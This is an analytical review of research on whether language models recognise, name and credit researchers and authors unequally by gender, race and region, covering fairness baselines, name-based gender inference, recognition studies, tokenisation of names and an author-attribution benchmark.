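*Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (Ekstrand, McDonald and colleagues, 2023) describes a competition in which systems recommended Wikipedia articles for editors to improve. For gender, the organisers set the target by averaging the existing distribution of articles with an equal split. Copying the existing distribution would have rewarded systems for reproducing Wikipedia's biases, while demanding equal shares would have ignored real differences in which articles were relevant. The organisers also found no good data on what the distribution would be without those biases.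 For the chestnut specialists, their method would set the target at (30 + 50)/2 = 40 percent women. This is a practical compromise, but the reasoning behind it doesn't show that weighting the two equally is fair.

Citations could serve as a baseline for two different reasons. Ekstrand, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Information Access Systems*, distinguish fairness as reward, which justifies unequal shares by unequal contributions, from fairness as fitness, which gives goods to whoever can make best use of them. If visibility is a reward, mentioning researchers in proportion to their citations has some appeal. On the fitness view, however, a journalist who needs someone to explain a dying tree may be better served by a little-cited pathologist with forty years in the field than by the author of a famous genetics paper.

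For the top 50, the ratio of 1.0 means that the chatbot does not, on average, favour men over women. The ratio doesn't measure how evenly the 120 mentions of women were spread among the six of them, and Singh and Joachims acknowledge that group measures can leave unfairness among the members of a group. The cut-off also needs to be justified, because the specialist in 51st place might have just one citation fewer than the one in 50th, yet she gets no mentions.

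The user's request can help determine which of these baselines to use. Singh and Joachims note that someone who searches for pictures of CEOs may expect roughly the true proportions of men and women, because they treat the results as a sample of the world. Someone who asks for the five most-cited authors is not asking for a sample, so a chatbot that listed less-cited women instead would be wrong.

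### The dispute over controlling for fame

Comparing only people of equal fame measures any disadvantage the chatbot adds, but excludes any effect of gender on fame itself. Women hold only 6 of the top 50 places, and a critic could argue that this is because their colleagues gave them too little credit. If so, a woman's work earns fewer citations, people write less about her, and the chatbot names her less often. An auditor who found a ratio of 1.0 in the top 50 might still conclude that the chatbot treats women fairly, because the ratio leaves out this disadvantage.

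Matching researchers by citation count may also skew the comparison. Suppose women's papers collect 20 percent fewer citations than equally good papers by men. A woman with 800 citations has then done work that would have earned a man 1,000. An auditor who pairs her with a man who has 800 citations is comparing her with someone whose work is weaker, and will call it fair when the model treats them alike.

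It is hard to establish how much discrimination citation counts reflect. Some of it could occur before there is anything to cite. *Women are credited less in science than men* (Ross, Glennon and colleagues, 2022) reported a gender gap in credit, and according to its 2023 *Author Correction*, the gap remains, after controls, for every job title except undergraduates. A researcher whose colleagues leave her name off a paper gets none of its citations, and matching researchers by citations cannot account for the credit she lost. There is also some evidence of a gap between men and women with similar records. *Systematic comparison of gender inequality in scientific rankings across disciplines* (2025) found that, among closely matched authors in the top 5 percent, women had 13.9 percent fewer expected citations than men, though the gaps were smaller and varied more by field under another matching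 method.

Other results go the opposite way. Goyanes and colleagues found that highly cited women had fewer citations than highly cited men, but more after adjusting for number of publications and career length. The women's h-index (the largest number h for which an author has h papers with at least h citations each) was still lower. Holmberg Sainte-Marie and Larivière discuss a review by Wu, which concluded that gender differences in citations to individual articles are small or absent, and that the well-supported disparity is in citations over a whole career. In Wu's earlier study of Canadian universities, differences in productivity largely accounted for the career gap.

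But adjusting for productivity could hide a disadvantage, just as adjusting for fame does. Goyanes and colleagues list reasons why women publish less, including lower academic positions and a larger share of childcare. *Quantifying gendered citation imbalance in computer science conferences* (2024) attributes much of the imbalance it found to homophily, the tendency to cite authors of one's own gender. In a field with mostly male authors, homophily leaves women with fewer citations even if nobody thinks less of their work, so it might explain the gap without making it fair.

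The critic's position also has a problem, because a model that repeated the literature without any regard to gender could still score far below 1 by headcount. So could a librarian using a citation index. An auditor who doesn't control for fame may therefore blame the model for disparities that already exist in society.

In *Are All Genders Equal in the Eyes of Algorithms?*, Urchs, Thurner and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of fairness, using terms from earlier work by Wachter and co-authors. "Bias-preserving" fairness requires a system to reflect the world without adding new distortions, while "bias-transforming" fairness requires it to correct the distortions already there. Urchs and colleagues choose bias-preserving fairness because they doubt that people with different values could agree on an ideal world or that anyone could measure one. That is a reasonable objection to setting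 precise targets but a weaker defence of the existing record, which is not neutral just because it is easier to measure. In their study of professors in Germany, men had more Google results than women, so an audit that matches people by Google results starts from an already uneven measure.

The invented figures show how one might divide responsibility for the gap between the literature and the chatbot. Women average 0.58 times as many citations as men and get 0.55 times as many mentions per citation. Multiplying these gives the headcount ratio of 0.32. The citation ratio comes from the literature, whether or not the literature is fair. The chatbot produces the other ratio by giving every mention to the top 50, although women have a larger share of the citations below that line than above it. It does this without preferring men to women of equal fame, and a comparison within the top 50 misses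 the loss entirely.

So fame matching can show whether a model treats otherwise similar men and women differently, but not whether women become less visible when journalists rely on the model. An audit that reports only a matched comparison leaves the second question open, even if it finds no difference.

### Changing only the name

Another way to isolate the effect of gender is to keep the work the same and change the name on it. This resembles counterfactual fairness, which *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) describes as a person getting the same output as they would if they belonged to a different group.

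*Who Gets Cited?* (He, 2025) gave models the abstract of a real paper and asked them to choose the most relevant references from a pool. The study replaced each reference's real authors with invented names, either all male or all female, and tested every reference both ways, so a preference for the male versions could not come from the quality of the papers. GPT-4o showed such a preference when the pool had more of one gender than the other, but none of the models tested showed a significant gap when the pool was evenly split. Anyone using a name swap to test for fairness must therefore still decide who else is on the list.

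Invented authors have no reputation, so this method cannot test which real people a model recognises. If an auditor replaced the pathologist's name with a man's, the model would have no training data about him. The swap also tests only part of the counterfactual. If she had been a man all along, different people might have hired her, cited her and written about her, and changing the name on a finished paper does not change that history. A chatbot could therefore pass every swap test and still have a headcount ratio of 0.32.

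### Guessing gender and ethnicity from names

Most of these comparisons also require knowing who belongs to which group. The best source is what people say about themselves, but *Origin, gender and academic age diversity indicators for UK research communities* notes that collecting this isn't feasible for very large datasets. Researchers often infer people's groups from their names instead.

*Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) cites overall error rates from 4.6 to 86 percent, depending on the tool, and up to 100 percent for some subgroups. It argues that nobody can put reasonable bounds on the error in a new setting without self-reported data, and that readers should not take results seriously without such a check. That standard would disqualify much of the research on citations. It seems more useful to ask in which direction the errors are likely to bias a result.

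Errors in inferring gender or race from names often go more in one direction than the other. Kwiek had someone check a sample of scientists by hand without seeing the labels from genderize.io, a widely used tool. Of 130 people the tool had labelled as women, 28 were men, while only 3 of the 129 it had labelled as men were women. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) found that surnames predict race less accurately for Asian and Hispanic women than for Asian and Hispanic men, partly because women take their husbands' names.

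Some names don't indicate a person's gender. In *Who Gets Counted?*, Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026) tested gender-inference tools on 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, deliberately including many that men and women share. Even the best possible tool, which would always choose the more common gender for each name, would have classified only 79.7 percent of people correctly.

Discarding uncertain cases can add to the bias. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* found that keeping only high-confidence labels disproportionately removes people from Asian countries. Language models also discard cases when they decline to answer. In a sample of North Carolina voters who had reported their own race, Pipal and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled only half the voters, and 89.3 percent of those labels were correct. A conventional tool restricted to its own most confident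 half got 94.1 percent right. The voters Haiku left unlabelled were disproportionately older Black people, and its labels overstated the 4.3-year age gap between White and Black voters by 6.0 years.

Mislabelling tends to shrink the differences between groups, because some members of each group are counted in the other. Pipal and colleagues found that assigning each voter a single most likely race understated the gap between Black and White voters in Democratic registration by 36 to 65 percent with every tool they used.

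The chestnut figures show the same effect. Suppose a tool mislabels a tenth of the women as men and a tenth of the men as women. It would count 340 women with 196 mentions and 660 men with 804, raising the headcount ratio from 0.32 to 0.47. If the auditor corrected the labels only for the people the chatbot mentioned, and not for the full list of specialists, the ratio would instead fall to 0.26, making the gap look larger than it is. This mistake is easy to make because looking up 50 famous people takes an afternoon, while looking up 1,000 specialists takes weeks.

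## Being known: whose names models remember

A chatbot answering from memory can name the chestnut pathologist only if its training left some trace of her. The most direct way to check is to give the model her name and see what it writes. Model recognition is a model's ability to state correct, specific facts about a named person. Recognising her is easier than producing her name in reply to a question about tree diseases. Recognition doesn't guarantee her any credit, since models sometimes leave out authors they can identify. But if models can identify fewer women than men with similar records, women start every later request at a disadvantage.

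### A hundred thousand physicists

In *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs*, Liu, Elekes and colleagues (2025) tested whether three language models recognised 100,000 physicists from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly work. (This is a different team from the Liu and colleagues who defined erasure.) The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024 and since replaced by newer ones. The prompt gave a scientist's name and asked for a profile covering research areas, affiliations, main collaborators and major contributions, or the reply "Not recognized" if the model didn't recognise the name.

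An automatic check then compared each profile with the records. Gender and region had to match exactly, and names, collaborators and publications needed a text similarity of at least 90 out of 100. Only 14.4 percent of Claude's output, 10.4 percent of Gemini's and 3.0 percent of GPT-4o's passed.

Before any adjustment, Claude had an estimated 2.79 percent chance of recognising a man and a 0.80 percent chance of recognising a woman. Men might simply have had longer careers and more citations, so the team fitted a logistic regression:

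Pr(recognised) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = β₀ + β₁ × group + β₂ × impact + β₃ × career stage

Impact covers citation and publication counts. If p is the probability that the model recognises someone, belonging to the group changes p by about β₁ × p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is about 0.02 when p is 2 percent and 0.25 when p is 50 percent, so the same disadvantage looks much smaller among obscure physicists than among well-known ones.

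With impact and career stage held constant, the estimated probabilities were:

| | Women | Men | Asia | North America |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.52% | 2.34% | 0.78% | 3.28% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.59% | 1.16% | 0.65% | 1.64% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45% | 0.69% | 0.31% | 1.02% |
| Has a Wikipedia page | 1.12% | 1.07% | 0.60% | 1.63% |

The gender gap had a p-value below 0.0001 in all three models, but in a sample this large even a trivial gap could be statistically significant. The gap is small in absolute terms, since GPT-4o would recognise 69 of 10,000 men and 45 of 10,000 women with comparable records. But it is large in relative terms, because women were only 51 to 65 percent as likely as men to be recognised, depending on the model.

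Among physicists with at least 10,000 citations, Claude recognised 71 percent of the men and 57 percent of the women. GPT-4o recognised 52 and 41 percent, and DeepSeek-V3, which the team added as a check, recognised 81 and 70 percent. The paper describes the gap as narrower at this level. The ratio of women's recognition rate to men's does rise, to about 0.8 or more, but the gap in percentage points is many times wider. These are also the physicists a journalist is most likely to want.

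The team also tested GPT-4o on highly cited people in fields with more women. It recognised a larger share of men than women in education (46.9 versus 31.7 percent), social science (57.1 versus 47.5) and health sciences (45.9 versus 43.0). The confidence intervals overlap enough that chance could account for any one of these gaps, so the results are only weak evidence that the pattern extends beyond physics.

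The regional gaps were wider. Claude was more than four times as likely to recognise a physicist at a North American institution as one in Asia with a comparable record. Asia, Africa and Latin America were the bottom three regions for every model.

Some of the regional gap may come from the test itself. The prompt gave no field or institution, so a model couldn't tell which of many physicists called Wei Zhang it was being asked about. OpenAlex also sometimes merges the records of people who share a name. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, a study of how many facts models store, Li (2026) examined highly cited computer scientists whom models rarely recognised and found that several owed their citation counts to namesakes in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. A researcher credited with a namesake's citations looks more famous than they are, so a model's failure to recognise them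 looks like bias.

The fact check could have affected the gender gap too. The prompt didn't ask for gender, so the check presumably inferred it from pronouns and similar cues in the profiles. If models tend to write "he" about physicists, the check would have rejected some otherwise accurate profiles of women.

The men's lead also disappeared when the team reversed the task, supplying details about a scientist and asking for the name. With the scientist's field and affiliations, the estimated chance of getting the right name was 26 percent for women and 27 percent for men. Adding collaborators raised this to 41 percent for women and 33 percent for men, and adding publications instead raised it to 47 and 42 percent. The intervals for women are wide (15 to 37 percent in the first case), so these results don't establish parity. But finding an expert is closer to this task than to writing a profile,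 so the gap in profiles may not carry over to finding experts.

### The Wikipedia puzzle

The last row of the table shows almost no gender gap. Among physicists with comparable records, women were 0.05 percentage points more likely than men to have a Wikipedia page, a difference well within chance (p = 0.571). But there is a regional gap, about as wide as Gemini's.

Equal coverage of women and men is puzzling because having a Wikipedia page seems to matter a good deal. After the same controls, the models were 7 to 11 percentage points more likely to recognise physicists who had a page. Fame could explain the difference, since editors write about people who are already well known. Liu, Elekes and colleagues therefore identified 53 physicists whose pages appeared between the training cutoffs of Claude 3 and Claude 3.5, which they give as October 2023 and April 2024. Only the newer model could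 have learned from those pages.

They compared the 53 with matched peers by a method called inverse probability weighting. A regression first estimates each person's probability, p, of getting a page, given their record. Each peer without a page then counts with a weight of p/(1 − p). Somebody who had an even chance of getting a page has a weight of 1, and somebody who had a 10 percent chance has a weight of one ninth. The estimated effect is

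share of the 53 that Claude recognised − weighted share of the peers that it recognised

This came to 27 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 17 to 37.

The paper calls this causal evidence, which may be too strong. Editors often write a page because something has happened, such as a prize or a discovery in the news, and a prize also produces articles outside Wikipedia. Weighting by citations and career stage doesn't remove that effect. The paper also doesn't report how many of the 53 the older Claude 3 already recognised, which would be useful to know.

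If Wikipedia pages do help, equal coverage there should have moved the models towards parity, yet women's chances were still at best about two-thirds of men's. Sampling error in the Wikipedia row is too small to explain this, because even the low end of the interval for women, 0.96 percent, is only a tenth below the men's rate.

The most likely explanation is that models are trained on much more than Wikipedia, and the rest of the web contains more text about men. For example, Urchs and colleagues found more Google results for male than for female professors in Germany. If so, Wikipedia's editors have corrected an imbalance that persists elsewhere.

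Some evidence suggests that Wikipedia editors have deliberately added pages about women. Bayer and Czarking0 (2026), in *Women in blue?*, review a census of 5,825 biology professors at leading US research universities. Women were less likely than men to have a page until 2018, but by 2024 they were 25 percent more likely. WIA Report's *Women Biology Faculty Are More Likely Than Their Male Peers …* (2026) gives the shares with a page as 9.36 percent of women and 7.47 percent of men. Editors affiliated with Women in Red, a volunteer project that writes biographies of women, created 78 of the 163 pages that women in the census had gained since 2015. The women with pages had fewer publications, fewer citations and shorter careers than the men with pages, so they may also have less written about them elsewhere. A German survey that Bayer and Czarking0 also review found that women were more likely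 than men to have a page in science and engineering, with no difference in other subjects.

Pages about women may also be less connected to the rest of the encyclopedia. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Bridging Wikipedia's Gender Gap, One Article at a Time*, articles on institutions or mentors mention women artists and scientists less often than men. A model can learn from every mention, so it has less to learn from when a woman's name appears only on her own page. However, the pages on women biologists tended to be longer than those on men. To settle the matter, Liu, Elekes and colleagues suggest using models whose training text is public and counting the documents that mention each physicist.

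One study gives a more favourable picture of women's presence in what models store. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) examined a large collection of facts extracted from a language model and found 1.31 women for every man among entries labelled "person" and 0.88 among entries labelled "human", compared with about 0.2 in Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. But only about 22 percent of these entries stated a gender, so the ratios overstate women's share if the model mentions gender more often for women than for men.

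### Better known for a tool than for a medal

Nobody seems to have repeated the physicist study on models from 2026. The closest work is *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (Li and Shi, 2026), which asked 36 models about 4,685 people and artefacts, including computer scientists, chefs, software and research methods. The 36 include GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which all now have successors, as well as some much smaller models.

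Each question gave a name and a short description, such as a mathematician's university and specialty, which helps with the Wei Zhang problem. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged the answers against a reference text. It gave an answer 1 if it contained at least one specific fact that was true of that person or thing, hard to guess and absent from the description, and 0 otherwise. The score, which Li and Shi call NameRank, is the average:

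NameRank(e) = (1/36) × Σ rec(e, m), summed over the 36 models

Here rec(e, m) is the judge's verdict on model m's answer about e. A score of 0.12 means about four of the 36 models recognised the person.

To check that models could not score by guessing, Li and Shi also invented 45 people, artefacts and papers. The fictional people and artefacts averaged 0.01. Fictional papers averaged 0.06, because a descriptive title reveals some of the content. The scores also depend on the judge. When GPT-5.1 judged a sample of the answers, computer science faculty scored 0.28, compared with 0.58 from Gemini, but the order of the groups in the sample stayed the same.

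| Group | NameRank |
| --- | --- |
| Winners of the Nobel Prize in Physics, Turing Award or Fields Medal | 0.96–0.98 |
| Named machine-learning methods | 0.92 |
| Open-source software projects | 0.87 |
| People who originated a named method | 0.65 |
| Computer science faculty | 0.55 |
| Authors of papers that won best-paper awards | 0.53 |
| Working researchers | 0.40 |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 0.12 |
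| Listed authors of the DeepSeek-V3 report | 0.10 |
| Listed authors of the GPT-5 system card | 0.09 |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people through distinctively named things they have made, and that credentials alone do little to make someone recognisable. The creation scored higher than its creator in seven of ten pairs. For example, the software library Tianshou scored 0.78, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 0.22. Answers to questions about a creator usually mentioned the tool, but answers to questions about the tool often left out the creator. Adding the tool's name to the description of its creator changed the average score by only −0.01, because the judge gave no credit for repeating information from the question.

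The ranking partly compares famous methods with ordinary people. A method has to be fairly prominent before anyone lists it, whereas many of the medallists never went into research. The pairs avoid some of this problem, but there are only ten. The three exceptions, including Andrej Karpathy, were well known for other reasons.

The low scores for members of large teams are harder to dismiss, because these engineers worked on some of the best-known software in the world. Even models trained after the DeepSeek-V3 report appeared recognised only 12 percent of its authors, compared with 1 percent for earlier models. Scores for established groups rose by 35 points between the same two sets of models, so the rise for the DeepSeek authors probably reflects general improvement, and being named on a long author list in the training text seems to help very little.

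If Li and Shi are right, a group whose names are less often attached to its work will be less visible to models, even when the work is well known. The gap in credit that Ross and colleagues reported between women and men in science would then make women less visible to models too. Similarly, if the chestnut pathologist bred a blight-resistant tree, gardening guides might describe it under its own name for decades without mentioning her, and a model could learn all about the tree without learning who bred it. Li and Shi didn't measure whether women or minorities have their names attached to fewer works, so applying their finding to these groups is an inference.

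Among computer science faculty, men scored 0.085 higher than women (p = 0.004), or about three more models out of 36. In two other samples of researchers, men led by 0.025 and 0.055, but neither difference was statistically significant. Writers and comedians showed almost no gap. These comparisons don't adjust for citations or career length, so they are weaker evidence than the physicist study that models add to women's disadvantage. But they suggest that the raw gap among computer scientists persists in newer models.

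The comparison also leaves out most East Asian women. Li and Shi inferred gender from first names with software that cannot classify most Chinese and Korean names in the Latin alphabet, and they excluded people with names it could not classify. Wang, Cervantez and colleagues explain in *The Legibility Gap* (2026) that transliteration removes the cues to gender that many names carry in their original script or pronunciation. Yet people with such names may be among the worst affected. Li found in an earlier study that models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames 22.6 percent of the time, compared with 44.6 percent for researchers with uniquely spelled names and similar citation counts.

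Geography mattered in the newer models as well. Computer science faculty in the United States averaged 0.64, those in China 0.33 and those in India 0.26. These averages don't adjust for citations, but when Li and Shi compared American universities at similar citation levels, faculty at MIT and Berkeley scored higher than those at San Diego and Irvine. The researchers attribute both gaps to the amount of English text that surrounds a person's work, such as newsletters, podcasts and tutorials. Asking the questions in Chinese changed no group's score by more than 0.04.

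Comparisons between older and newer models can also mislead, because a model that declines to answer looks the same as one that lacks the answer. On one set of hard questions in Li's earlier study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15 percent and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, declined 85 percent. Sonnet 4's overall score was 21.5 points lower, and Li thinks most of that drop reflects caution. A group's score could therefore fall from one model to the next even if the newer model has just as much information about the group's members.

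### Well-cited and little-cited researchers

Citations explain only part of who gets recognised. In Li and Shi's sample of 603 researchers, they accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Kalhor and Mashhadi (2025), in *Remembering Unequally*, which *EPJ Data Science* published in 2026, tested their effect in a different way, by asking models to list researchers' coauthors. For every combination of ten fields and eight world regions, they drew ten researchers from the most-cited quarter and ten from the least-cited, which left 1,596 people after four dropped out. The models were DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout and Mixtral 8x7B, without web search. Each researcher's score was

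coauthors in the database whom the model named / coauthors in the database

DeepSeek R1 found 21 percent of the coauthors listed on Google Scholar for highly cited researchers and 9 percent for little-cited ones. Llama 4 Scout found 12 and 6 percent, and Mixtral 15 and 8 percent. All the scores were higher when measured against OpenAlex, using a slightly different denominator to allow for its much longer lists. DeepSeek R1 then scored 70 and 35 percent.

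Two surnames counted as a match if they were more than 60 percent similar, so a model that wrote "Miller" could get credit for "Mills". Highly cited researchers tend to have more coauthors, which allows more accidental matches. But when Kalhor and Mashhadi raised the threshold to 90 percent, DeepSeek R1's OpenAlex scores fell to 33 and 10 percent and the relative gap grew, so accidental matches don't seem to have produced it.

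When checked against OpenAlex, DeepSeek R1 scored higher than the much smaller Mixtral for highly cited researchers (70 versus 63 percent), but both scored 35 percent for little-cited ones. If this holds more widely, making models bigger won't by itself improve their results for obscure people.

With Google Scholar as the standard, DeepSeek R1 showed no significant gap between highly cited and little-cited researchers in clinical medicine, and only a weak one in Sub-Saharan Africa. Kalhor and Mashhadi suggest that the training data may represent little-cited researchers there relatively well. But "highly cited" is relative to the field and region, so the most-cited researchers in Sub-Saharan Africa may instead be nearly as unfamiliar to the model as their less-cited colleagues.

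Little-cited researchers aren't a social group, so this gap is not itself differential visibility. But it produces differential visibility wherever groups differ in citations, as men and women do on Kwiek's lists of the most-cited scientists. The coauthor lists may not add a gender gap of their own. In an earlier study, Kalhor and Mashhadi found no evidence of gender bias in the names that models listed, but they did find ethnic bias. The models listed too many Asian and White names, and reconstructed the networks of Asian and White researchers more accurately. This seems to conflict with Li's result for East Asian surnames, although listing coauthors and describing a person are different tasks.

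### Names in pieces

A model's tokeniser treats names differently before the model learns anything about the people who have them. It splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so "Emily" may be a single token while "Emilee" splits into "Emi" and "lee". Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, checked how 12 tokenisers handle nearly half a million first names from Florida's voter register. Only 4,052 names were single tokens in all 12.

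Nayeem and Rafiei then took 7,469 fairly common names clearly associated with a race and gender. Of the names associated with White men, 64.8 percent were a single token in at least one vocabulary, compared with 12.1 percent of those associated with Black women.

Short and popular names are more likely to be single tokens, but that doesn't explain the whole gap between groups. Among names of equal length and popularity, the odds of being a single token were 3.36 times as high for men's names as for women's, and 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people as for names associated with White people. If a name associated with White people had an even chance of being a single token, a comparable name associated with Black people would have a chance of about 30 percent.

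Popularity here means the number of Florida voters with the name. Tokenisers usually build their vocabularies by joining fragments that often occur together in a large body of text. A name that many people have but that rarely appears in that text is therefore unlikely to get its own token, and part of the gap may also reflect who gets written about.

Nayeem and Rafiei tested whether the split makes a difference inside a model, using 200 pairs of names. Each pair had one single-token name and one that splits into two or three tokens, both associated with the same race and gender and similar in length and popularity. They put the names into prompts about fellowships, hiring, health and loans, and measured how probable three small open models made certain adjectives at an intermediate stage of processing. In the fellowship prompts, "excellent" counted towards promise and "lacking" against it.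 Averaged over the models, single-token names shifted 2.2 to 2.7 percentage points of probability towards the adjectives that fit the task, such as "excellent" for fellowships and "worried" for health.

One model, Ministral, showed the reverse pattern for loans. The average effects for hiring and health had changed direction by the final stage of processing, so a difference inside a model may not appear in what it writes.

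Nayeem and Rafiei don't claim that splitting a name into several tokens causes differences in behaviour. They couldn't observe how often each name occurred in the models' training text. A frequent name is likelier to get its own token and also gives the model more to learn from, so frequency could produce both the single token and the stronger associations. Comparing two models trained on the same text with different tokenisers could separate the effect of tokenisation from that of frequency. Nayeem and Rafiei did show that artificially shifting a model's internal representation of a name could change a later choice, but this tests the effect of the representation, not of how the name is split.

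Their experiments also concern adjectives, and recalling facts about a person may work differently. Asian names give reason to doubt that tokens explain much of the gap in model recognition. Among first names of equal length and popularity, those associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders had 1.55 times the odds of being single tokens as those associated with White people. Yet in Li's study, models recognised researchers with common East Asian surnames half as often as those with unique names. First names and surnames aren't directly comparable, but the larger problem for these researchers may be that many people share their names.

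## Being credited: when a model leaves out the author

A model may fail to credit someone it can identify, as GPT-5.1 did with Alice Walker. That example comes from AttriBench, a test by Berman and colleagues published in April 2026.

### How the test matches authors

The quotations come from an older collection called JSTET. Berman and colleagues kept those of 5 to 30 words, took at most ten per author, and removed any listed under more than one name. The authors were 82 percent White and 64 percent male. White men typically had about three times as many Google results as Black women, so a test on the raw collection would have confused the effects of race and gender with those of fame.

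The team labelled authors from Wikidata where it had the information, and otherwise used a label only if two language models gave the same one. Most of the gender labels came from Wikidata, but most of the race labels came from the models. Tools are bad at guessing race from names, but this is less of a risk here because these authors are public figures, and a hand check of 200 of them found only two with a wrong label.

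The measure of fame, h, is the base-10 logarithm of the number of Google results for the author's name. An algorithm went through the smallest group one author at a time and looked for an author in each of the other groups with a similar h and, if possible, a similar number of quotations. It accepted the set if

(1/M) × Σⱼ (hⱼ − hᵣ)² < 1

Here hᵣ is the value of h for the author from the smallest group, hⱼ is the value for the match from group j, and M is the number of other groups. A difference of 1 in h is a factor of ten, so the rule on its own would allow a match between someone with 10,000 results and someone with 90,000. But the algorithm began its search near the closest candidate and corrected for drift as it went, and the group averages came out almost identical.

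This produced two datasets. One has 742 authors in each of four groups (White men, White women, Black men and Black women). The other has 831 authors in each of four racial groups (White, Black, Latino and Asian) and is not divided by gender.

The team tested 11 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi-K2.5 and Llama-4 Maverick. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. In the direct prompt, the researchers asked who wrote the quotation. In the indirect prompt, they asked for a brief summary of the context in which the author wrote it, which made the name relevant without requesting it. They ran both prompts with and without extra text containing the author's name, such as a chatbot might get from a web search.

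They call a failure to credit the author under the indirect prompt "suppression", and measure it in two ways. Let a(q) be the true author of quotation q, and M(q) the set of people whom the answer names as its author. For a group g:

S_omit(g) = Pr(M(q) is empty | indirect prompt, name not supplied, a(q) in g)

S_evid(g) = Pr(a(q) is not in M(q) | indirect prompt, name supplied, a(q) in g)

The chance that an answer names nobody is different from the chance that it fails to name the right person even though the prompt includes that person's name.

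### What the models left out

Even when asked directly, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 named the right author for only about 25 to 27 percent of the quotations in the first dataset, and six of the 11 models got fewer than 10 percent right.

Every model was most accurate at attributing quotations from White men. GPT-5.1 correctly attributed 34 percent of these, compared with 25 percent for White women, 24.8 percent for Black women and 22.9 percent for Black men. Claude's figures were 35.7 percent for White men and between 22.5 and 25.6 percent for the other groups. The divide between White men and the other three groups is clearer than the one between Black women and everyone else. Berman and colleagues' figures for direct prompts show Black women with the lowest accuracy in only five of the 11 models, counting one tie, although the researchers describe this pattern as consistent.

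In the second dataset, GPT-5.1 got 32 percent right for White authors, 23.4 percent for Black authors, 18.1 percent for Latino authors and 16.9 percent for Asian authors.

With the indirect prompt, the models often named nobody. These are the rates of suppression, in percent, for five of the models:

| | White men, no name supplied | Black women, no name supplied | White men, name supplied | Black women, name supplied |
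| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.1 | 63.9 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54.4 | 68.9 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 25.8 | 40.3 | 4.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 71.1 | 81.5 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 29.1 | 42.1 | 15.1 | 25.6 |

Across all 11 models, the average omission rate was about 47 percent for White men and 61 percent for Black women. White women and Black men mostly fell in between, averaging about 57 and 58 percent. In the second dataset, the average rate was 48 percent for White authors, 56 percent for Black authors, 58 percent for Latino authors and 61 percent for Asian authors.

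Supplying the name cut GPT-5.1's gap between White men and Black women from 16.8 points to 0.3. It also reversed Claude's gap, though Claude's rates were so low that the reversal hardly matters. Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B still had gaps of more than 10 points. GPT-5.1 also still had a gap between some groups. In the second dataset, with the name supplied, it failed to credit 4.2 percent of the White authors' quotations and 12.1 percent of the Asian authors'.

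Berman and colleagues also tried adding a request to the indirect prompt to mention the author "if relevant". When the author's name was not supplied, this helped somewhat, but White men were still credited most often. When the name was supplied, every model credited at least 97 percent of the quotations in every group of the first dataset. Llama-4 Maverick, which had failed to credit a quarter of Black women's quotations, now credited 99.1 percent of them. The model could therefore find the name in the text, and a slight hint was enough to override whatever had made it omit the name more often for Black women.

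### Not knowing and not saying

S_omit doesn't establish that a model could have given the author's name but left it out, which is what the word "suppression" suggests. When asked directly, GPT-5.1 could name only about a quarter of the Black women in the test, so for most of their quotations it had no correct name to leave out.

An invented example with 100 authors from group A and 100 from group B shows how one might separate the two causes. When asked directly, a model can name 30 of the authors in A, and it names 20 of them unasked. In B, it can name 20 and names 10 of them unasked. If it never gives a wrong name, it leaves out 80 authors in A and 90 in B, a gap of 10 percentage points.

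Let k be the share of a group's authors that the model can name when asked, and s the share of those that it also names unasked. The share it credits is then k × s, which is 0.30 × 2/3 for A and 0.20 × 1/2 for B. The gap splits into two parts:

(k_A − k_B) × s_A + k_B × (s_A − s_B) = 0.10 × 2/3 + 0.20 × 1/6

The first part, 6.7 points, comes from missing knowledge. It is the gap that would remain if the model were equally likely in A and B to name an author it could identify. The other 3.3 points come from reticence.

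(The split isn't unique. One could weight the difference in knowledge by s_B and the difference in reticence by k_A, which gives 5 points to each. Neither choice is more correct, so it's safer to report both.)

Berman and colleagues don't calculate how much of the gap in credit comes from differences in what the models know, but their figures allow a rough estimate. When nobody asked for the author, GPT-5.1 correctly credited 18.3 percent of White men's quotations and 11.4 percent of Black women's. Dividing these rates by its accuracy when asked directly gives the share of quotations it credited among those it could attribute, which is about 54 percent for White men and 46 percent for Black women. Differences in knowledge explain between 4.2 and 5.0 points of the 6.9-point gap, depending on which group's share is used as the weight. For Claude, they explain between 7.9 and 8.7 points of a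 10.1-point gap.

This assumes that a model can name an author on request whenever it does so unasked. That won't always be true, and a proper version would check each quotation separately. Still, it fits the results when the researchers supplied the name. For these two models, most of the disadvantage in correct credit seems to come from what they can recall. For Llama-4 Maverick and GPT-OSS-120B, reticence must play a part, since a gap of 10 points remained even when they didn't need to recall the name.

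There is a puzzle left over, though. GPT-5.1's gap in omission was 16.8 points, more than twice its gap in correct credit. The rest must be wrong names, because an answer under the indirect prompt either names nobody, names the right author or names only other people. Subtracting the first two from 100 gives the third:

| | Names nobody | Names the right author | Names only the wrong author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
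| GPT-5.1, White men | 47.1% | 18.3% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.1, Black women | 63.9% | 11.4% | 24.7% |
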